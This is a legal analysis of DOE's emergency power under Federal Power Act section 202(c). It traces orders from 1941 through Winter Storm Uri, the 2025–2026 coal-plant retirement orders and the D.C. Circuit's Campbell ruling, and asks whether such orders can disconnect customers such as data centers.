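According to Rolsma, DOE once used its emergency authority to make reluctant utilities cooperate, but that changed over the last decade. Starting in the first Trump administration and continuing under President Biden, grid operators facing blackouts used it mainly to run power plants beyond their pollution limits.

Before 2015, a DOE order could require a plant to run when environmental law forbade it. That year, the FAST Act, which also added section 215A, amended section 202(c) so that a company is not liable for breaking an environmental rule in order to comply with an emergency order. Because of this protection, a company may want DOE to order it to do something it is already willing to do.

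The Grand River Dam Authority, a state-owned utility in Oklahoma, received the first order of this kind in April 2017, as LexBlog reported. Federal limits on mercury and other toxic air pollutants were about to force it to close a coal unit, and a fire and flooding had left the utility without the two units meant to replace it. DOE let the coal unit run for 90 days.

In this case the utility needed the unit for "dynamic reactive power support", which keeps the voltage on the lines stable. A grid can have enough energy in total and still fail because the voltage in one area collapses. The order therefore addressed slightly more than a shortage of fuel or power plants, although the danger was still that customers would lose power.

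The longest run of orders since 2000 began two months later. PJM asked DOE to let Dominion Energy Virginia keep using two coal units at Yorktown that did not comply with the same pollution rules. PJM expected shortfalls in hot weather, and the region needed the units until the utility finished a new transmission line. DOE renewed the order repeatedly, keeping the units available from June 16, 2017, to March 8, 2019, or 630 days. PJM could call on them only when needed to keep the grid reliable. The emergency was largely predictable, but it would end when the line was finished.

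California's grid operator made a similar request in September 2020, during extreme heat. For eight days, DOE let it run certain power plants at full output despite their emission limits and permits. DOE issued the same kind of order for Texas five months later, in a much larger crisis.

### Winter Storm Uri

In February 2021 Arctic air moved unusually far south into Texas. Forecasters expected temperatures well below any the state had seen in decades, and ERCOT expected electricity demand to exceed its most extreme winter forecasts. On February 12 Governor Greg Abbott declared a disaster in all 254 counties. The same day, the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, gave power plants higher priority for natural gas deliveries. On the morning of February 14 ERCOT asked homes and businesses to use less electricity.

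ERCOT also applied to DOE that day. It warned that these steps might not be enough to avoid rotating outages of up to 4,000 megawatts, and that many power plants could not run at full capacity without violating federal pollution permits. State environmental regulators had already indicated that they would be lenient about their own limits, but only the federal government could waive the federal ones. Acting Secretary David Huizenga signed the order at 8:51 that evening, Washington time. It took effect immediately and lasted through February 19.

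The order found an emergency "due to a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities", and other causes. It directed ERCOT to call on the listed gas, coal and oil plants if it decided that it needed them to meet demand. ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2021) explained to power companies that there were two situations in which a plant could exceed its limits:

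1. A plant was running, but a federal permit kept it below its maximum output. It could now go up to the maximum.
2. A plant was offline, or would have to shut down, because of a permit. If ERCOT instructed it to be available, it could now offer all of its capacity.

Several conditions applied in both situations. A plant could exceed its limits only while ERCOT had declared one of the two highest levels of its energy alert. ERCOT first had to exhaust the other reasonable options, including imports, demand reductions that customers had agreed to, and generators at customers' own sites. The extra power had to be offered at no less than $1,500 per megawatt-hour, presumably so that it would not displace available cleaner power. ERCOT had to tell DOE every day which plants were using the exemption, and later report how much they had polluted and how much money they had made. Companies that broke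 the conditions could still be liable under federal law.

The outages were far worse than ERCOT had forecast. Less than six hours after Huizenga signed the order, power plants were failing so quickly that ERCOT told utilities to start disconnecting customers. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), a report by FERC and NERC staff, found that at the worst point ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of load shedding, five times the figure in its application. This was the largest controlled load shedding in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

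ERCOT had little choice but to order outages. As supply fell short, the grid's frequency dropped to a dangerous level and stayed there for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, many more plants would have disconnected automatically, and the whole network might have collapsed. Many utilities could not rotate the outages because ERCOT needed so much load cut and they had to spare so many circuits serving critical customers. A review released by CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, describes water outages, burst pipes and limited access to health care across the city.

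ERCOT, not DOE, ordered this load shedding under its own operating rules, and the local utilities carried it out. Before the outages started, ERCOT notified companies that it would probably "need to resort to rotating outages", and nothing in the notice suggested that it needed federal permission. DOE's order was meant to let power plants produce more so that fewer customers would lose power. It required ERCOT to call on customers who had agreed to use less, but only as a step before letting plants exceed their pollution limits.

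The order could help only a little because frozen equipment and fuel supply problems, mostly with natural gas, caused about three-quarters of the plant failures that FERC and NERC examined, and waiving pollution limits could not fix those. On February 17, during the outages, the Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that DOE's emergency authority seemed unlikely to affect the event, especially since Texas had few lines for importing electricity.

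Uri therefore offers little support for a federal power to cut customers off. Millions of people had their power cut deliberately while a section 202(c) order was in force, but the cuts and the order had separate legal foundations. Uri does show how quickly the Secretary can act, since DOE received the application, considered it and issued the order on the same Sunday.

### Weather orders since Uri

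Most later weather orders have followed the same model. California's grid operator received one in September 2021, during a combination of wildfires, heat and drought, and it and a neighboring operator received others during the September 2022 heat wave. ERCOT and PJM each received one during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and ERCOT received another during the heat of September 2023. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*, notes that every order from 2020 to 2024 responded to extreme weather and was requested by a company or grid operator. She also says they all lasted between one and four days, but the Hurricane Laura order lasted 46 days and the 2021 California order lasted 60. The pace then rose sharply, with 23 of the 39 events since 2000 beginning in 2025 or later. Winter Storm Fern alone led to 20 orders in early 2026, some of which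 let grid operators call on customers' backup generators, and a series of heat waves led to more that summer.

### What the orders have in common

The table sets out the main orders up to 2024. The lengths come from Klass and Owen and the Congressional Research Service.

| Date and place | Cause | Command | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, Southeast | Defense production and drought | Connect systems; generate and deliver power | Wartime |
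| 1947, Pacific Northwest | Rising demand after the war | Connect systems | 8 years |
| 1966, Georgia | Repeated local outages | Connect systems | 5 years, 9 months |
| 1972, Cleveland | Isolated system at risk of shortage | Connect systems | No end date |
| 2000–2001, California | Idle plants, low water, market turmoil | Generate, deliver and transmit on request | 7 days, then extended |
| 2002, Long Island | Fear of a shortage | Operate undersea cable | 47 days |
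| 2003–2004, Northeast | Regional blackout | Operate undersea cable | 18 days, then extended |
| 2005–2007, Washington | Plant shutdown likely to cause outages | Keep plant running | 558 days |
| 2005, 2008 and 2020, Texas | Hurricane damage | Connect Texas grid to a neighbor | 34 to 48 days |
| 2017, Oklahoma | Fire and flood at replacement units | Run coal unit past pollution deadline | 90 days |
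| 2017–2019, Virginia | Unfinished transmission line | Run coal units despite pollution limits | 630 days |
| 2021, Texas (Uri) | Extreme cold | Run plants beyond pollution limits | 5 days |
| 2020–2024, other heat and cold | High demand, plants out of service | Run plants beyond pollution limits | About 1 to 60 days |

The FPC or DOE issued each of these orders because customers had lost power or might lose it, and none of the orders responded to any other danger. The causes ranged from a world war to an unfinished power line. The orders required connecting systems, running power plants or moving electricity, and none of them cut off a customer.

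The order for Hurricane Milton in October 2024 comes closest to an exception. Duke Energy Florida expected the storm to knock out power to so many customers that there would be too little demand for some of its gas-fired units. Running those units at low output might violate their air permit, because they could give off too much formaldehyde. Shutting them down was also risky, because a cold unit could take eight or nine hours to restart and the storm might damage it in the meantime. Duke asked DOE to let the units keep running at low output, and DOE agreed, on condition that Duke first try to sell the extra power.

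Even in the unusual Florida case, the emergency was a shortage, which DOE expected within days. The immediate problem was a surplus of generation, but DOE approved the request because, once crews repaired the lines and customers came back, Duke might not have enough plants running to serve them and might have to impose rotating outages.

Wartime spies and saboteurs, dangerous factories and criminal businesses all used electricity during those ninety years, but the list of orders contains no attempt to stop any of them by cutting off their power. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that nobody ever asked the FPC or DOE to deal with a danger unrelated to energy supply, so the record cannot show that they would have refused. That reply has some force, because the only refusal described here, during the oil embargo, also concerned the supply of energy.

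The supporter could also cite the orders for Uri, Elliott and Milton, which all list "other causes" as well as shortages, but none of them identifies a separate cause that the phrase covers. All three describe bad weather and plants that could not run. By 2021 the phrase had become standard wording in DOE's orders, and it was still only that when DOE used it in May 2025 in its first order for the Campbell coal plant.

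## The plant-retirement orders of 2025 and 2026 and the ruling that narrowed "emergency"

DOE worded its May 2025 order for the J.H. Campbell plant like earlier ones but used it for a new purpose. Campbell, a coal plant of roughly 1,400 megawatts on the eastern shore of Lake Michigan, was due to retire on May 31. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, and the regional grid operator, MISO, to keep it available to run. Neither had asked for the order. Rives (2026), who covered the case for S&P Global, reports that there were no blackout warnings in the region at the time.

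A local regulator or grid operator had wanted DOE to step in at Potomac River and Yorktown, but Campbell's regulator and grid operator had approved its closure. Consumers Energy had spent several years planning to replace the plant with new and expanded sources. The D.C. Circuit later recounted that the Michigan Public Service Commission and MISO found these sources would more than make up for the lost generation, with cleaner and cheaper power.

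### The 2018 plan

The first Trump administration had considered something similar. In March 2018 FirstEnergy Solutions, a company with struggling coal and nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, asked DOE for a section 202(c) order that would make PJM pay to keep such plants open. PJM replied that there was no emergency. That June, President Trump told Energy Secretary Rick Perry to prepare steps to stop the closures.

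A draft memo that leaked at about the same time proposed that DOE make grid operators buy power from a list of threatened coal and nuclear plants for two years. It relied on section 202(c) and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defense. Its main argument, based on security, was that plants that store fuel on site could keep running if an attack or accident cut off natural gas. The administration dropped the plan, so no court ruled on it.

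### From one plant to seven

In 2025 DOE began issuing orders to delay plant retirements. Inside Climate News' *What Is an Energy Emergency?* counts 13 orders by mid-May 2026, covering six plants. Besides Campbell, these were Eddystone in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil, and the four coal plants listed in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026): Craig in Colorado, F.B. Culley and R.M. Schahfer in Indiana, and Centralia in Washington State. The six plants could together produce about 4,300 megawatts, according to Utility Dive.

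In June 2026 DOE also ordered the city-owned utility in Orlando, Florida, to keep running the Stanton plant's 465-megawatt coal unit, which the utility planned to convert to natural gas. Dorsey & Whitney's *June Energy Law Month in Review* notes that DOE cited future demand from "potential data centers". DOE made the same finding as for Campbell, according to a copy of the order that the Environmental Defense Fund attached to its challenge.

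Each order lasted about 90 days. As of March 2026, DOE had issued a new one every time an order expired, so a plant that was supposed to close could stay open indefinitely.

### The shortage DOE described

For the first Campbell order, DOE relied on a NERC summer forecast that put MISO at "elevated risk" of running low on reserves when demand was high or power plants produced little. DOE also cited the closure of 1,575 megawatts of gas and coal capacity in MISO's region since the summer of 2024, and the results of MISO's latest capacity auction, in which power plants are paid to commit to being available. The auction had secured enough capacity for the year, but new plants in the northern and central zones were not adding enough to offset the region's losses.

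DOE cited more evidence when it renewed the order in August. Campbell had generated about 664,000 megawatt-hours in June, during a heat wave. MISO had issued alerts on more than 40 of the 69 days between June 11 and August 18. A survey of the region's utilities projected a capacity shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, growing to 8.2 gigawatts in 2030. DOE called this a "potential longer term resource adequacy emergency", meaning that the region might eventually lack enough power plants to meet expected demand. The word "potential" fits poorly with the statute, which requires an emergency that "exists".

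The challengers disputed what this evidence meant. Minnesota and Illinois told DOE that MISO's alerts were common and did not indicate an emergency. Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the environmental groups, said NERC was warning of a smaller surplus, which might force MISO to import power, limit exports or ask customers to use less on hot days. He saw no great risk of blackouts.

DOE also specified that Campbell would not count as a capacity resource, so it could not sell its availability in MISO's auction. DOE explained that Campbell's presence could lower auction prices and discourage companies from building the new plants the region needed. Michigan and the environmental groups objected that such decisions belong to FERC.

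### DOE's argument for a broad power

Anyone who wants to challenge a section 202(c) order must first ask the Department of Energy (DOE) to reconsider it. In January 2026, DOE answered the requests about the August order and explained thoroughly how it reads the section.

DOE first argued that section 202(c) leaves the judgment to the Secretary's discretion and expertise, because it applies "whenever" the Secretary "determines that an emergency exists". It compared the section to the futures-trading law in *Board of Trade v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979). In that case, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, lifted a lower court's block on an emergency order that suspended trading in wheat futures. The judges reasoned that Congress had left such emergencies to the commission's expertise. The comparison helps DOE on who decides, but it doesn't help a Secretary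 who wants to act against dangers outside the power system, because the futures law also ended its list of emergencies with a catch-all, which Congress limited to major disturbances of the market.

DOE next argued that an emergency need not be imminent. The word "imminent" does not appear in section 202(c), and DOE reasoned that because a shortage of power plants can take years to fix, a Secretary who had to wait until a blackout was about to happen could do little about it. DOE cited the passage on bad planning in its 1981 rules and the FPC's 1947 order for the Pacific Northwest, which was meant to prevent an expected shortage even though the FPC noted that supply was adequate at the time.

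DOE answered the remaining objections briefly. It said that it can issue an order without a request, and that state authority over power plants doesn't prevent an order because section 202(c) is one of the Act's exceptions to that authority. It also said that the court in *Richmond Power & Light* had merely upheld a decision not to use section 202(c).

This reading gives the Secretary a great deal of freedom over how likely a shortage must be and how soon it must come, but less over the kind of danger, because even DOE's broadest argument was about keeping the grid working. DOE did treat "other causes" as a separate category of emergency, alongside sudden demand and shortages, which would leave room for an emergency with no shortage. But it described the section as a power to respond to "threats to the Nation's electric infrastructure", and the harm it wanted to prevent at Campbell was the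 loss of power to homes and businesses. It also quoted a 2013 House committee report that said emergencies need not come from bad weather, natural disasters or terrorism, but the committee was talking about emergencies "related" to reliability.

### The challengers' argument

Michigan, Minnesota, Illinois and a coalition of environmental groups argued that the ordinary meaning of "emergency" is "sudden, unexpected, imminent conditions", as quoted in Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. On that reading, a supply gap that can be foreseen years ahead would be for planners to address.

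In her request for rehearing, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, accepted that "other causes" allows "some measure of flexibility" about the events that lead to an emergency, a concession that matters for outside threats. She insisted only that the circumstances be extraordinary. Her case didn't depend on a narrow reading of "other causes", because she could win by showing that conditions in the Midwest were not an emergency, whatever had caused them.

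The challengers also argued that section 202(c) is a last resort. Chagnon compared it to a car's emergency brake, and said that a driver who sees a red light ahead uses the regular brake. The regular brake here was the ordinary planning system, in which states review utilities' plans, grid operators study whether a plant can safely close, and FERC oversees the markets. Congress had also created a separate process for long-term reliability in section 215, the basis for NERC's standards, and the environmental groups said DOE was bypassing it.

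Their remaining argument was about the division of authority between the federal government and the states. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), written by lawyers who had filed a brief against DOE, explains that states decide what kinds of power plants they have and where to put them. If a forecast of tight supply counted as an emergency, the Secretary could take over those decisions one plant at a time. Minnesota and Illinois went further and called DOE's references to the President's energy policies evidence of a pretext for supporting fossil fuels.

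### What the judges asked

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judges Cornelia Pillard and Robert Wilkins of the D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 15, 2026. Robert Stander, arguing for DOE, said Congress had given the Secretary "sole discretion" to decide "how much risk is too much risk". He added that coal plants are hard to bring back once they retire, so the time to act is before they close.

Pillard asked Stander what limited this power. He answered that an order needs "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order". That standard governs how much evidence the Secretary needs without defining what the evidence must prove.

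Wilkins asked the other side whether something foreseeable, such as climate change, was an emergency. Many people call it one, he said, and although the devastation won't come tomorrow, preventing it requires action now. Lucas Wollenzien, arguing for Michigan, replied that other regulators and other parts of the Act could deal with long-term problems. He could have replied that climate change is not itself a shortage of electricity, but news accounts of the hearing don't report him saying so. Wilkins seems to have been asking about foreseeability, not about whether section 202(c) covers harms unrelated to the power supply. Srinivasan asked whether DOE should step in only after all other efforts to stabilize the grid had failed.

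### How the court reached its ruling

The court ruled against DOE on September 11, 2026, in an opinion by Pillard. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) reports that the vote was 3–0 and that the ruling was the first defeat for this series of orders.

Pillard began with the plain meaning of the text and read section 202(c) as a power to address an identified risk of a substantial shortfall in energy supply, when that risk requires immediate action. This reading makes it harder to justify an order based on a general sense that supply is getting tighter, because the risk must be identified and the shortfall substantial.

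She then considered the order of the subsections:

- Section 202(a) helps utilities and states coordinate voluntarily, which they now do largely through regional grid operators.
- Section 202(b) lets FERC order a connection or a sale of power, but only if a state or utility asks.
- Section 202(c) lets DOE order similar things without being asked, in an emergency.

The subsections move from voluntary cooperation to federal compulsion on request, and then to compulsion without a request. Pillard inferred from this that Congress saw section 202(c) as "essentially the last alternative among the three". The order of the subsections would be weak evidence by itself. The trigger in section 202(c) does not mention states, and Congress let the federal agency act on its own motion and without notice, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to let others try first.

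The argument based on the states' role is stronger. States decide which plants companies build, expand or shut down, and they are responsible for planning for adequate supply. DOE's reading would let the department choose its preferred power sources in any state and bypass that state's planning process. Pillard saw this as a further reason to treat federal intervention as rare and authorized only when states, their utilities and grid operators "are unable or unwilling to respond".

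She also found support in past practice, writing that the government had used the section for short-term crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather, and not as a substitute for long-term planning by the states. This is true of most of the orders, but those for the Pacific Northwest and Yorktown dealt with problems that lasted much longer than a storm. Those cases still differ from Campbell, because the companies or the grid operator wanted the federal order.

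Pillard then stated the holding. DOE must identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply", and that risk must call for "immediate action by DOE in particular" rather than action by the states.

The Campbell order failed this test. According to Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the court found that DOE had shown "the mere possibility" of a shortfall, without specific details of how severe it might be, when and where it might happen, or how likely it was. The court also worried that DOE's approach "invites frequent federal interventions", a line quoted in Howland's *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026). It granted the petitions and vacated the order, canceling its legal effect.

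### What the test excludes

The requirement that harm come from an inadequate electricity supply excludes small or vague shortfalls. It also excludes any harm that people would suffer even with enough electricity, including harm from the gas leak and the dangerous AI system that the broad reading of "other causes" would have covered. The cause can be strange or unprecedented, as long as it results in a shortage.

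An emergency must require immediate action by DOE, which excludes problems that can wait and problems that someone else is already handling. Campbell's closure was a clear example, because Michigan's regulators and MISO had studied it and approved a replacement plan. A heat wave that forces a grid operator to run plants beyond federal pollution limits would meet that requirement, because the operator needs the power at once and a state cannot waive the federal limits.

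On timing, the challengers wanted the court to require an imminent shortage, but it required a need for immediate action, which can arise months before a shortage. Suppose an owner plans to demolish a power plant next week, detailed studies show that a nearby city will probably lose power next summer without it, and the state refuses to do anything. The harm is months away, but it can only be prevented now. An order to save that plant might well pass the court's test, so some of Stander's argument about retiring plants survives if DOE can back it with specific evidence.

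Someone defending an order against an outside threat would try to limit the ruling to its facts. Both sides in the Campbell case agreed that the danger was a shortage of electricity, but disagreed about whether it was serious and urgent enough and who should deal with it. A court's remarks on an undisputed point that didn't affect the outcome don't bind later courts in the same way as its decision on the disputed points. The defender could therefore argue that the judges never had to decide whether a danger unrelated to supply can be an emergency.

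This argument is respectable but probably wouldn't succeed. Pillard presented the supply requirement as part of the holding and derived it from the plain meaning of the text. *Richmond Power & Light* had described the section in nearly the same way in 1978. Her reasoning about the states applies even more strongly to an outside threat. If DOE may not use an electricity emergency to take over the states' planning for power plants, it is hard to see why it could use one to police what customers do with their power, which is even further from its ordinary work.

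### After the ruling

On October 26, 2026, DOE asked the court to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc (before all of the court's active judges). It argued that the panel had wrongly read section 202(c) to require deference to state actions. That objection concerns the requirement that the situation call for action by DOE in particular. Success on that point alone would have given DOE more freedom to override state planning, but DOE would still have needed a risk of inadequate supply.

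West Virginia and 12 other states supported DOE in a brief on November 3, arguing that the panel had improperly limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Power flows across state lines, which helps explain why states are divided over a ruling that protects their own authority. When one state lets a plant close, its neighbors may have less to import on a hot day, and they have no vote in the decision.

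DOE issued its seventh order for Campbell on November 13, before the court had answered (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Environmental groups said they were "evaluating all legal options". By then Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open.

DOE could issue a seventh order after losing in court because each order is legally separate. The court canceled only the May 2025 order, which had expired that August, because the petitions it decided concerned no other order. A court that reviews the seventh order will have to apply the September test to DOE's evidence for that order. DOE can try to strengthen its case by saying when, where and how badly supply would fall short, but it will also have to explain why the problem calls for federal action when Michigan has already planned for it.

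On December 7, the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced that the D.C. Circuit had refused to rehear the case (*Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order*, 2026). The outcome affects DOE's whole practice of keeping plants from retiring on schedule (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 2026).

The ruling binds every future three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, including any that hears the pending challenges to other plants' orders. It does not bind the other federal appeals courts, where the government is generally free to keep arguing for its own reading. But challengers can usually choose the D.C. Circuit, and therefore its narrower test, wherever the plant or customer is. The Federal Power Act lets them take an order either there or to the appeals court for the region where the utility is located or has its main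 office.

Only the Supreme Court can now overturn the ruling directly. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, predicted in May that the losing side would probably appeal there, according to Utility Dive. The government normally has 90 days after a denial of rehearing to ask the justices to take a case, so the deadline here is about early March 2027. The justices could adopt DOE's view of foreseeable shortages and state planning without addressing dangers unrelated to electricity, since neither side needs them to decide that.

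Congress could also amend the section, and members have introduced bills to do so, S. 4337 in the Senate and H.R. 7977 in the House. The most important wording for an outside threat is "other causes" and the list of commands. An amendment that dealt only with retiring plants would not change either.

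## What a section 202(c) order can command, and whether it can cut off load

Suppose a heat wave is coming, the grid operator expects to run short of power, and nobody else can fix the problem in time. In a valid emergency like this, section 202(c) lets the Secretary order "temporary connections of facilities" and "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The Secretary chooses whichever of these "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest".

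The terms overlap. A connection joins two systems that normally run apart. Delivery means supplying power to a utility or a customer, and interchange is an exchange of power between neighboring systems. Congress did not mention disconnecting anyone, and no court seems to have decided whether these terms imply the authority to do so.

### The case for a power to disconnect

The best argument that a section 202(c) order can cut off load is that an order to deliver power can already require this during a shortage. If a town needs 100 megawatts and only 90 are available, a utility ordered to deliver full power to the hospital and the waterworks has to disconnect other customers. On this view, an order that names the customers to disconnect only makes explicit what the delivery order already requires.

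Section 202(b), the ordinary authority to order a connection or a sale, lends this some support. It bars any order to sell or exchange power that would impair a utility's ability to serve its own customers adequately, a limit that section 202(c) doesn't contain. The Secretary can therefore apparently send power away from customers who need it in an emergency, and some of them may lose service.

The statute also lets the Secretary require "such" delivery as, in the Secretary's judgment, will best meet the emergency, which presumably includes deciding how much power goes where. A supporter would say that if the Secretary can cut a factory's delivery to half the usual amount, the Secretary can also cut it to zero.

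The gas industry has a precedent too. In *FPC v. Louisiana Power & Light* (1972), the Supreme Court let the FPC ration natural gas among a pipeline's customers during a shortage, including industrial customers whose gas prices the FPC could not regulate. The Natural Gas Act did not explicitly mention curtailment, but the Court found the power to curtail in the FPC's authority over the transportation of gas, which is the equivalent of electric transmission.

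### The case against it

Section 202(c) lets an order "require" the items on the list, all of which are ways of supplying electricity. The power to require supply does not include the power to cut it off, just as a law that lets an official require bakeries to sell bread does not let the official close a bakery. Describing a cutoff as a delivery of zero electricity does not bring it within the section.

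Section 202(c) contains nothing like the shutdown power that Congress had written into the Communications Act a year earlier. That 1934 act let the President "cause the closing" of radio stations during a war or national emergency.

The rest of the section is written for orders under which somebody receives power. If the companies affected by an order can't agree on terms, the Secretary may set them, including the compensation one company owes another. This makes sense when one utility sends power to its neighbor, but it is an odd fit for an order to open a switch, since nobody receives power under it.

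Section 201 also denies federal regulators jurisdiction over local distribution facilities "except as specifically provided", and most customers get their power through such facilities. A court could find a power to disconnect those customers only by inferring it from the word "delivery", which is hard to call a specific provision.

PJM's *FPA 202(c) Temporary Connection and Exchange of Facilities during Emergency* reproduces DOE's main rules and the statute, including a 2015 amendment that protects companies from environmental liability for "any omission or action" necessary to comply with an order. Congress was writing about pollution rules, and "omission" can describe a plant that generates under an order without running its pollution controls, so the word does not necessarily mean that an order can tell a utility to stop serving someone. Elsewhere in the same amendment, Congress again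 described an order as one that "requires generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission".

The gas precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the FPC was allocating scarce gas under its ordinary authority over pipelines, which is broader than the short list of emergency commands in section 202(c). In *Northern States Power v. FERC* (1999), an appeals court read the agency's power over electricity more narrowly, holding that FERC could not make a utility curtail its own retail customers on the same terms as wholesale users of its lines.

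On the wording alone, the opponents have the better case. In a real shortage, though, disconnecting some customers lets a utility keep serving others, and a court might well uphold an order to do that. The Secretary would then have authority to ration electricity, but that authority would not help against a dangerous site on a grid with electricity to spare, because disconnecting the site would not supply anyone else.

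### Shortages and curtailment in section 202(g)

Another part of the same section deals with who goes without. Congress added section 202(g) in 1978, and under it FERC must make utilities do three things:

- report any shortage they expect that would affect their wholesale customers
- file contingency plans for shortages
- "accommodate" shortages in a way that considers public health, safety and welfare and treats everyone they serve "without undue prejudice or disadvantage"

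Congress expected that utilities would sometimes have to cut customers off. A supporter of the broad view can therefore argue that the Secretary's power to direct a utility's deliveries in an emergency includes the power to direct those cuts.

But in section 202(g) Congress had utilities plan the cuts under general rules from FERC, and it did not mention orders from the Secretary. An order that singled out one customer would also fit poorly with Congress's aim of sharing the burden fairly, although the word "undue" leaves room for treating a customer differently for a good reason. Section 202(g) was enacted 43 years after section 202(c), so it is only modest evidence of what the older text means. It also covers only shortages and the circumstances that may lead to them.

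### What DOE has ordered

The Congressional Research Service, which describes the section as allowing almost any change to how the system operates, found a much narrower record. By its account, orders from 2000 to 2024 either ran generators or linked the main Texas grid to its neighbors. (The orders to operate the Cross-Sound Cable are a third kind, but they too moved power to people who needed it.)

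It also found no order on DOE's website requiring a generator to produce less. Grid operators routinely curtail generators, for instance when a windy region produces more power than its lines can carry. Even though Congress named generation among the things the Secretary can order, nobody has tested whether the Secretary can require less of it.

The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) does not describe any of the year's orders as directing load shedding. Several orders treat load shedding as the outcome to avoid, and they quote a NERC standard that already requires every grid operator's emergency plan to provide for it.

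DOE has stretched the list furthest in Puerto Rico. In May 2025, after an island-wide blackout, it issued two orders to the government-owned Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority. POWER (2026), a trade magazine, reports warnings at the time that the island could face up to 135 days of forced load shedding. One order told the authority to run certain power plants, and the other told it to clear vegetation around specified transmission lines. The Congressional Research Service found no other order since 2000 like the vegetation order. DOE has renewed both repeatedly, most recently through February 5, 2027, and has added maintenance of the lines themselves.

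The vegetation order covered cutting back shrubs, which is neither generation nor transmission, so DOE must have reasoned that the power to require transmission includes the work that keeps a line in service. The same reasoning would cover disconnecting a customer whose faulty equipment was about to bring down a line, but not one who was doing the lines no harm. The order is also a doubtful precedent because it appears to be untested, with no challenge listed by POWER as of April 2026.

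### The backup generation orders

In 2026 DOE began using section 202(c) to take customers off the grid for short periods. In a January 22 letter to grid operators across the country, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (Department of Energy, 2026), Secretary Chris Wright said that tens of gigawatts of backup generation were idle. He would consider letting an operator direct those generators to run as a last resort before blackouts if it told DOE, "even merely by phone call", that it expected an emergency.

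As Winter Storm Fern approached, ERCOT forecast demand of about 84,000 megawatts for the following Monday, above its winter record of 80,560 megawatts. ERCOT's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asked for authority to have customers use their own generators "instead of grid power". Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the order that evening.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) covered backup generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. ERCOT could call on them during its highest alert level, the one for load shedding, or just before declaring it. The order lasted three days and exempted generators that serve a critical need, such as those at military sites, hospitals, 911 call centers and water treatment plants.

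ERCOT then explained to customers how this would work:

1. DOE had given ERCOT a list of data centers that were subject to the order, and ERCOT would notify each one. Other customers with at least one megawatt of backup generation could opt in, after which they too had to comply.
2. Nobody had to do anything until ERCOT sent an email with an explicit instruction.
3. On receiving it, the customer had to switch promptly to its own generators to serve its facility.
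4. When ERCOT ended the instruction, the customer had to wind the generators down, because the order no longer authorized their use.

Most backup generators are not set up to feed power into the grid. ERCOT told owners who lacked its approval to feed in power that they could comply only by disconnecting part of their load from the grid and supplying it themselves. This reduces demand on the grid as much as switching that load off would, but the data center's computers keep running. If they didn't, the orders would be much harder to defend as orders for "generation".

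ERCOT also kept these instructions separate from load shedding. It would send them only to the customer, and the local utility did not have to act even if the customer ignored them. A data center on the list could still lose grid power during ordinary load shedding.

Seven grid operators requested and received such orders that winter: ERCOT, PJM, two Duke Energy companies in the Carolinas, and three municipal organizations in Florida. Under the Florida orders, more than 100 local entities used about 300 megawatts of backup generation on February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). Hundreds of Publix grocery stores also ran their generators during the storm.

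More orders followed during hot weather. DOE's list shows 12 that covered backup generators between May 18 and October 12, including two extensions, all for PJM, Duke Energy Carolinas or the Southwest Power Pool. Most lasted about a week or less. On the evening of July 2, conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators, according to DOE's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026).

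### PJM's request to disconnect data centers

PJM wanted a firmer method than email. In January it had planned to have transmission line owners contact local utilities, which would then contact the customers. PJM told data centers in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) that the order was mandatory, but the procedure still depended on reaching each one and having it switch over.

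PJM asked for more in its May 17 *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), which said the order "should expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers from grid power so that the sites would transfer to backup generation automatically. This relies on the sites' backup systems, in which batteries run the computers when grid power fails, for the short time the generators take to start.

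DOE granted the order the next day without that permission. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) said only that PJM could call on transmission owners and distribution companies "to implement this order as needed". In June PJM filed a second request under the same title, which defined large loads as those of at least 50 megawatts and described a new procedure for bringing their generators online within 15 minutes. PJM asked DOE to make clear that utilities could take "lawful actions" to carry out the order, "including by disconnecting large loads". The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33* (2026) quoted this request in its account of the emergency but did not repeat it in its directives. PJM's July 13 request left out the disconnection wording.

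DOE did not explain the omission. It may have thought "as needed" already covered disconnection, or that state rules on retail service should decide the matter, or that section 202(c) doesn't authorize it. PJM's phrase "lawful actions" suggests that PJM had some doubt too, because an action the order authorized would not need a separate legal basis.

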